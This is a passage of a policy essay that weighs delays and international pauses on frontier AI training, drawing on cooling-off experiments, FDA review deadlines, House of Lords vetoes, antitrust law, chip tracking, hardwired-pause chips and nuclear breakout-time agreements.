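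ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026) describes a study of counties between 1991 and 2019, which found that waiting periods reduced suicides less where a neighboring state had none. A national or regional rule would therefore probably work better. Distance from places without a rule would not protect a delay on an AI model that people can reach over the internet.

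Bargaining experiments test cooling off more directly. In *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (2008), Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz recruited 1,250 people for a game in which one player proposes how to divide ten units of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing, but people often refuse unfair offers out of anger. After 24 hours, the researchers unexpectedly let the players who had received offers reconsider.

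When the offer was two of ten lottery tickets for €500 prizes, 31 of 112 people refused at first and 23 refused a day later. When the offer was two of ten euros, refusals fell only from 40 to 37 out of 94. The researchers conclude that cooling off works when the stakes feel high. The evidence for this is thin, because the lottery-ticket result depends on 11 people who switched to accepting and three who switched to refusing. The published p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only for a fall in refusals. A two-sided test would give about 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

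Grimm and Mengel (2011), in *Let Me Sleep on It*, found a far larger effect from a delay of only about ten minutes. People accepted fewer than 20 percent of low offers without the delay and 60 to 80 percent with it. Together, the two experiments make it likely that delay can change angry decisions, but the size of the effect varies too much to predict.

Whether the second decision was better is also debatable. Accepting two units earns more than refusing them, but someone who refuses an insulting offer may be defending a principle, and if nobody did so, insulting offers might become more common. Similarly, a director who objects to a model on day 1 and gives in on day 14 may have calmed down or may just have got tired of arguing.

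### Deadlines for reviewers

Deadlines can also make a review worse. In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees in return for faster reviews, with targets of 12 months for an ordinary drug and six for an urgent one. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals then bunched just before the deadline. For drugs approved in the last two months before their deadline, the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high as for drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

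FDA staff replied that the study's data had errors and that the difference was not significant after correction. The researchers stood by their conclusion. In 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues published a fuller analysis that again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems.

Another possible objection is that difficult drugs take longest to review and would cause more problems even without a deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, help to answer it. They found that approvals in several countries surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that drugs approved at these times are associated with more serious side effects. These dates don't make a drug harder to assess, so haste is the more likely explanation.

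The deadlines may still have done more good than harm. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that quicker access to drugs under the 1992 law saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe led to the loss of at most 56,000. People who need a drug suffer while they wait for its approval, and these figures are a serious argument against slow review of any useful technology.

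The drug studies probably apply better than the other evidence to an AI reviewer such as CAISI, because in both cases trained staff judge a company's evidence under pressure. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI's staff would have even more reason than the FDA's to finish on time with a superficial report, because a late report could no longer delay the release. The favourable balance of lives saved over lives lost may not apply to AI, since it depends on the FDA being able to withdraw a bad drug before it kills too many people, and nobody can withdraw published weights. Letting reviewers extend a deadline once would relieve some of the pressure.

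### How often the House of Lords changes the law

The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but rarely has to. *The Policy Impact of Defeats in the House of Lords* (Russell and Sciara, 2008) found that when the Lords voted against the government on a bill, the government eventually accepted the defeat about four times in ten, though its majority in the House of Commons could have reversed it.

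Counting a government's defeats misses the concessions it makes to avoid them. Russell and Gover therefore traced the origins of more than 4,000 proposed amendments to 12 bills in *Legislation at Westminster* (2017). The government formally proposed almost every amendment that passed, but most of its substantial amendments responded to points raised by members of either house, so Parliament had more influence than the formal origins suggest. Researchers who study an AI review panel will need the same kind of evidence, including early drafts of training plans, because a company that expects an objection may change its plan before anyone objects.

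Governments give way to the Lords partly because parliamentary time is short and a public argument is embarrassing. A company in a hurry to start training would feel similar pressure, so even a panel that could delay a run for only four weeks might win real changes. The panel would have less influence if the company had no launch date to meet or didn't care about its reputation. The Lords and the government also have to keep working together, as the EU's member governments do.

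None of this shows that the changes were improvements. In October 2008 the Lords voted 309 to 118 against letting the police hold terrorism suspects for 42 days without charge, and the government dropped the plan. A later government cut the existing limit from 28 days to 14, which suggests the police could manage without the longer period. But people who value security and liberty differently will disagree about whether the Lords were right.

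The War Crimes Bill, which the Lords rejected in 1990 and 1991, offers even less support for suspensive vetoes. Many peers doubted that courts could fairly try people for crimes committed almost 50 years earlier. The delay did not persuade the Commons, which passed the same bill again unchanged. The resulting law has produced one conviction, and the peers' doubts about the evidence look reasonable in hindsight.

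## Can a delay hold when companies and states compete?

The House of Lords could delay the War Crimes Bill without worrying that another parliament would pass it first. But if an AI company delays a model while its rivals carry on, it loses some or all of its lead, and the world may get the same technology slightly later from somebody less careful. Anthropic relied on this race objection when it dropped its promise to pause.

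Competition doesn't rule out a delay, but the delay has to be shorter than the company's lead unless it also binds rivals. Suppose a company is L months ahead and stops for D months, while its nearest rival advances at a fraction s of its usual speed. The company loses s × D months of its lead, so it stays ahead as long as D is less than L ÷ s. With a three-month lead and a rival at full speed, it can stop for up to three months. If a law slows the rival to half speed, the company can stop for up to six months, and if the law stops the rival completely, there is no limit.

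The objection also assumes that losing the lead would make the world less safe. If the rival is equally careful, the company that stopped loses money and influence, but the public is in no more danger. People who raise the objection usually have China in mind and think an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI would be a danger in itself.

### How long is the lead?

Amodei thinks US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department analysis similarly put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the US frontier.

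On these figures, Amodei's 60-day waiting period would not need China's agreement. Gould and Bostock estimated that it would delay superintelligence by 126 days, about four months, which is less than the American lead over China. But that delay is longer than most American companies' leads over each other, so the law would have to bind all of them. The extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk is also longer than the lead over China. To get that much time, the United States would have to slow China down or accept losing its lead.

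ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that an American slowdown would also slow China down, because Chinese companies depend on American models. They use *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. They also buy training data more cheaply some months after American companies have paid full price, and copy techniques that Americans have already shown to work.

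The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the leading US developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation lets Chinese developers close about half of that lead, which leaves a gap close to the seven months that researchers observe between public releases. ChinaTalk adds two months to the gap because American companies keep their best models internal for longer.

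If American companies held each finished model back from the public for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy it, so the gap between the two countries might hardly change. But the American companies could still use the models internally, so a release delay doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, as ChinaTalk accepts.

Limiting the computing power available for research would slow that growth, but it would also shorten the lead. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, each halving of American computing power would set American companies back a little over three months. One halving would be tolerable. The AI Futures Project's second option, which leaves at most 5 percent of computing power for making models more capable, could be too much. If companies now use half their computing power for that purpose (a figure invented for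 illustration), the option would cut this share tenfold and set them back about 11 months, which is longer than the whole lead. Chinese companies would have less to copy, which would offset part of the loss.

Copying also helps a follower catch up but not overtake. If all American companies stopped all development, Chinese companies could keep learning from the models already released and might catch up in seven months to a year. After that they would have to advance with their own chips, and they don't have many. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* cites an analysis that put Huawei's total computing capacity at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

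American developers have recently made copying harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If these defences last, the American lead should grow and allow a longer delay, but that delay would do less to slow China. ChinaTalk points out that the defences mostly hide a model's reasoning. A customer can still see the code the model writes and the tools it uses, which is enough to train a rival coding model.

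### Who would slow down together?

Some people who build frontier models want governments to make a shared slowdown possible. *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,000 AI company employees signed in July 2026, asked the US government only for the ability to slow down, so someone could support it without wanting a slowdown yet.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has welcomed the idea of a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September call for one, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leadership called it a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the call as an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of global AI governance. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips. TechRadar's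 *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". He calls this lead "breathing room", but a Chinese official could reasonably see it as a plan to keep China behind.

The two governments agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline restricts nobody, but they would need something like it before they could discuss suspected cheating on a delay.

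China may also be less committed to the race than the objection assumes. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for artificial general intelligence and mainly want to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care and government. If so, China would lose less from a limit on frontier training that left existing models in use. But a government's priorities can change quickly, and the same article notes that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence.

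Others think a pause would be wrong even if everyone joined. Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first is about racing. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he would not, perfect verification would not change his mind, and he should defend the other two reasons in more detail. TechRadar reports that Amodei's September essay briefly considered a global pause while governments reached an agreement, but called such an agreement "unlikely".

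The AI Futures Project wants a joint pause. In its *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Semafor describes it, the United States and China temporarily stop frontier research while they prepare for safe development. The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor that its members are "not exactly de-growthers" and want the benefits of AI without the risks. Carlsmith is less hopeful. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he says he is fairly pessimistic even about domestic regulation, and more so about international restraint, but he thinks political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world.

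### Does competition law allow companies to slow down together?

If governments won't act, companies could try to agree among themselves. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying companies "can and should" set standards together while legislation is pending. But he wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

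The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering its benefits. An agreement between AI companies to train fewer models, or train them later, looks a lot like such a deal.

Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for public safety and said this argument belonged in Congress. AI companies that agreed to pause would probably have to make a very similar argument.

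A company can decide to stop on its own, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. Companies can also lobby together for a law that slows them all down. Sharing information about safety flaws or agreeing on how to test models carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on dates, because it doesn't directly limit anyone's output. The harder case is a public offer to slow down if rivals do the same, such as Anthropic's offer to wait 60 to 90 days. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using an earnings call to invite its only real rival to collude. A regulator might treat a safety offer more leniently, but no court has ruled on one.

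NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports Amodei's suggestion that governments help organise the discussions and grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. Congress would have to define the exemptions carefully, because companies could also use a meeting about release dates to protect their profits. A law imposing the same wait on every frontier developer would be simpler, because the companies wouldn't need to agree. It would also bind a company that refused to join a voluntary agreement. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants compulsory rules because a single company that ignores voluntary ones could endanger everyone.

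### Tracking chips and watching data centres

Governments that agreed to stop large training runs would each need to know that the others had stopped. Most proposals would check this through chips, because computing power is the hardest part of AI development to hide. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, and a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced ones.

Peter Barnett of MIRI describes the main steps in *The Closing Window*. Governments would have to find the existing chips before they could gather large clusters into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory so that they went only to approved sites. They could discourage sales to small buyers and have those buyers rent computing power over the internet, which would keep the hardware in a few places.

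New chips could also report their location. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a key that only it holds. Because nothing travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within four milliseconds of the server's message shows that the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow down its position. Barnett proposes that chips stop working unless they can prove their location. At a hearing in June 2025, a member of Congress promoted a weaker measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips and require companies to tell the government when they find that chips have been diverted (U.S. Congress, 2025).

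Inspectors who know where a chip is must still determine whether it is training a new model or running an existing one, which is known as *inference*. Network traffic is one clue, because chips that train a large model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a finished model can run on a few chips with little outside contact. Researchers have only prototypes of tools that could reliably distinguish training from inference when a government is trying to fool them. If nobody trusted the tools, Barnett says, the last resort would be to switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it, which would also stop the chips' useful work.

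AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* replies that governments don't need to wait for better tools. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each frontier company, with broad physical access and permission to read its messages and work logs. A company could hide a training run from them only if many employees kept the secret every day. The proposal is probably right that this would catch most cheating at known companies, but the inspectors would not find a secret laboratory. Chinese inspectors who read Anthropic's messages would also learn how it trains its models, which is knowledge the United States is trying to protect. American officials would therefore probably accept such inspections only if they feared AI more than they feared China.

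Governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But missiles are large and do nothing useful in peacetime, while data centres earn money and hold private information, and some belong to the military. For the military ones, Barnett suggests satellite images, electricity use and purchase records as partial substitutes for inspections.

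### A pause built into the chips

The *hardwired pause*, which a group of researchers proposed in October 2026, would make training difficult even for someone who wanted to cheat. Three of the group, professors of economics, statistics and philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley, explain it in Mint. Factories would stop making chips that can train models and instead make chips that run approved models quickly but are impractical for training new ones. In some of these, the model's structure and weights would be built into the circuit. As the new chips became plentiful, governments would phase out the old ones.

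Chips built for one model already exist, but few customers want them because a better model soon makes them obsolete. A pause on new models would remove that problem and give chipmakers a commercial reason to cooperate. Scientists could still use training chips at declared, internationally supervised sites.

The plan relies on the fact that few companies can make advanced chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML relies on one German company, Zeiss, for mirrors. The professors conclude that a pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

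That condition matters a great deal. They estimate that going significantly beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. Starting from an assumed 300,000 chips today, the table shows how many would do the same job in the same time if the computation needed fell at a steady rate.

| Computation needed falls by a factor of | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
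|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 a year | 133,000 | 40,000 | 5,200 |
| 3 a year | 33,000 | 1,200 | 5 |
| 60 a year | 83 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

The estimates Barnett cites for past progress range from 3 to 60. A ten-year pause would therefore need progress to be much slower than in the past. Progress might slow that much, since Carlsmith expects a shortage of computing power to slow research. But the approved models would still be running, and if they are good at AI research, they could find better training methods without training anything. The governments would have to choose models that are weak at AI research or restrict what people ask them to do.

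Building the weights into the chip also makes mistakes harder to fix. If somebody found that an approved model helped with biological weapons, its developer could add filters around it but couldn't retrain it without replacing the hardware. The professors themselves point out that governments would need a fairly complete count of existing chips, and that a developer whose model was built into millions of chips could overcharge unless regulators stopped it. They add that the early years would be the most dangerous, since the old chips would still work and the United States would have far more of them than China.

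The professors argue that governments tempted to cheat would be playing a repeated game, in which a cheat gains now but loses later when the agreement collapses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country values each year of the pause at 10, each year of an open race at 6, and each year of secretly racing alone at 20. If the others take a year to notice, the country gains 10 and then loses 4 a year, so the losses take two and a half years after discovery to cancel the gain. If they notice within three months, the losses cancel it in under eight months. The agreement is therefore more stable when detection is fast and leaders are patient.

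This reasoning fails if a country can win permanently by cheating once. A country that expected a secret superintelligence to make it unbeatable wouldn't worry about later punishment. So the most important feature of an enforcement system is the ability to catch cheating before the training run finishes.

### Breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran already used this idea. It limited Iran's uranium and centrifuges so that the country would need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb, an interval called the *breakout time*. If Iran had broken the agreement, other countries would have had a year to notice and respond.

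An AI agreement could likewise keep every party a set time away from a forbidden capability, such as an AI that improves itself without human help. The limits would depend on how fast a skilled and well-funded cheat could get there. If the forbidden capability took 10²⁷ FLOP to train and a country could hide 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, training would take a little over three years at the speed assumed earlier for MIRI's chip limit. If somebody then published a method that cut the computation by two-thirds, the breakout time would fall to about one year. The governments could restore the original breakout time by reducing the number of chips a country could plausibly hide, or by withdrawing the most capable models that a cheat could use to speed up its research.

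This approach improves on a fixed compute threshold because it treats chips, methods and existing models as parts of the same risk. A pause that allowed stronger models but fewer chips could be just as safe. The approach also gives inspectors a time limit, since detecting a violation and responding to it must together take less time than the breakout.

Breakout time is much harder to estimate for AI than for uranium. Physicists know how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much computation a dangerous AI needs. Each better model also helps researchers build the next, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't make the rest easier to produce. An agreement could allow for this uncertainty by aiming for an estimated breakout time of two or three years, so that the true time would probably be at least one. With models as capable as today's, meeting that target might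 require destroying the weights of the strongest ones. Barnett considers verified deletion an unsolved problem. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and training leaves many copies on different machines.

The Iran deal also shows that a breakout limit can work technically and still fail. The United States left in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran then expanded its enrichment, and within a few years its estimated breakout time had fallen to weeks.

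### Would a ban need exhaustive surveillance?

Opponents of a training ban object that governments could enforce it only by monitoring every powerful computer in the world, and that a system able to do this would endanger freedom. Supporters reply that enforcement doesn't require monitoring everyone. The Berkeley professors accept that one person training a small model on one computer may be impossible to detect. But a cheat who wanted to go well beyond the frontier would have to divert a huge number of chips for months and convince others that the chips were doing ordinary paid work.

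The reply is convincing for a limit near today's frontier. It is weaker for MIRI's agreement, which would monitor groups of chips worth about $500,000, and weaker still for a ban on research. Barnett suggests tracking the researchers who could advance the frontier and regularly interviewing them about their work. He thinks there are few enough for this to be practical. But it means monitoring people and their ideas, which most free countries would find much harder to accept than seals on a data centre.

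The objection also becomes stronger with time. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control where it runs, and it can run on a handful of chips. Enforcement would then require something close to the surveillance that critics fear. So the objection is a good reason to doubt a ban that starts late, but a much weaker reason to doubt one that starts before such models exist.

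### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett mainly argues that governments may decide to restrain AI only after they have lost the ability to do it. He lists 15 changes that would make restraint harder and judges how easily governments could reverse each one. The table lists the most important changes.

| Change | Why it weakens restraint | Can governments reverse it? |
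|---|---|---|
| Chips spread to many owners and countries | Inspectors can't find enough of them | With difficulty |
| Developers learn to train across many small sites | A large run no longer needs a large data centre | With difficulty |
| Training methods improve | Dangerous models fall below the limit | Almost impossible |
| A developer trains a dangerous model | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
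| Somebody publishes or steals its weights | Anyone with a few chips can run it | Almost impossible |
| People and businesses come to depend on AI | Voters and investors oppose limits | With difficulty |
| AI companies gain political influence | They can lobby against limits | Yes |
| States refuse inspections | Rivals can't trust each other to comply | Yes |

Some of these changes make others worse. For example, if chips spread widely, each improvement in training methods gives more people enough hardware to exceed the limit. Most of these changes are already under way, and companies continue to publish research on training across separate sites.

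Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help develop a directly harmful one. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic suggests that current models may come close to meeting this definition, so part of the window may already have closed. Governments could still keep the problem from getting worse.

Barnett admits that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, so he wants governments to act before they have proof. On its own, this argument could justify almost any restriction at any time. It is a better argument for the measures he proposes, which would not stop AI development. Governments would track chips, pay for research on monitoring, require companies to report capabilities and incidents, and exchange information with rivals. These measures are much like the brakes Carlsmith wants to build early.

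His advice to keep chipmaking concentrated is harder to follow. He favours export controls on chipmaking equipment, but controls also encourage China to build its own industry. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that the Chinese authorities didn't let AI companies buy the advanced chips that US regulators had approved for sale to China. The controls probably still slow China down, because it can't yet replace ASML's best machines. If it eventually does, though, a worldwide pause will need inspectors in Chinese chip factories, and the Chinese government will have little reason to admit them unless it wants the pause too.
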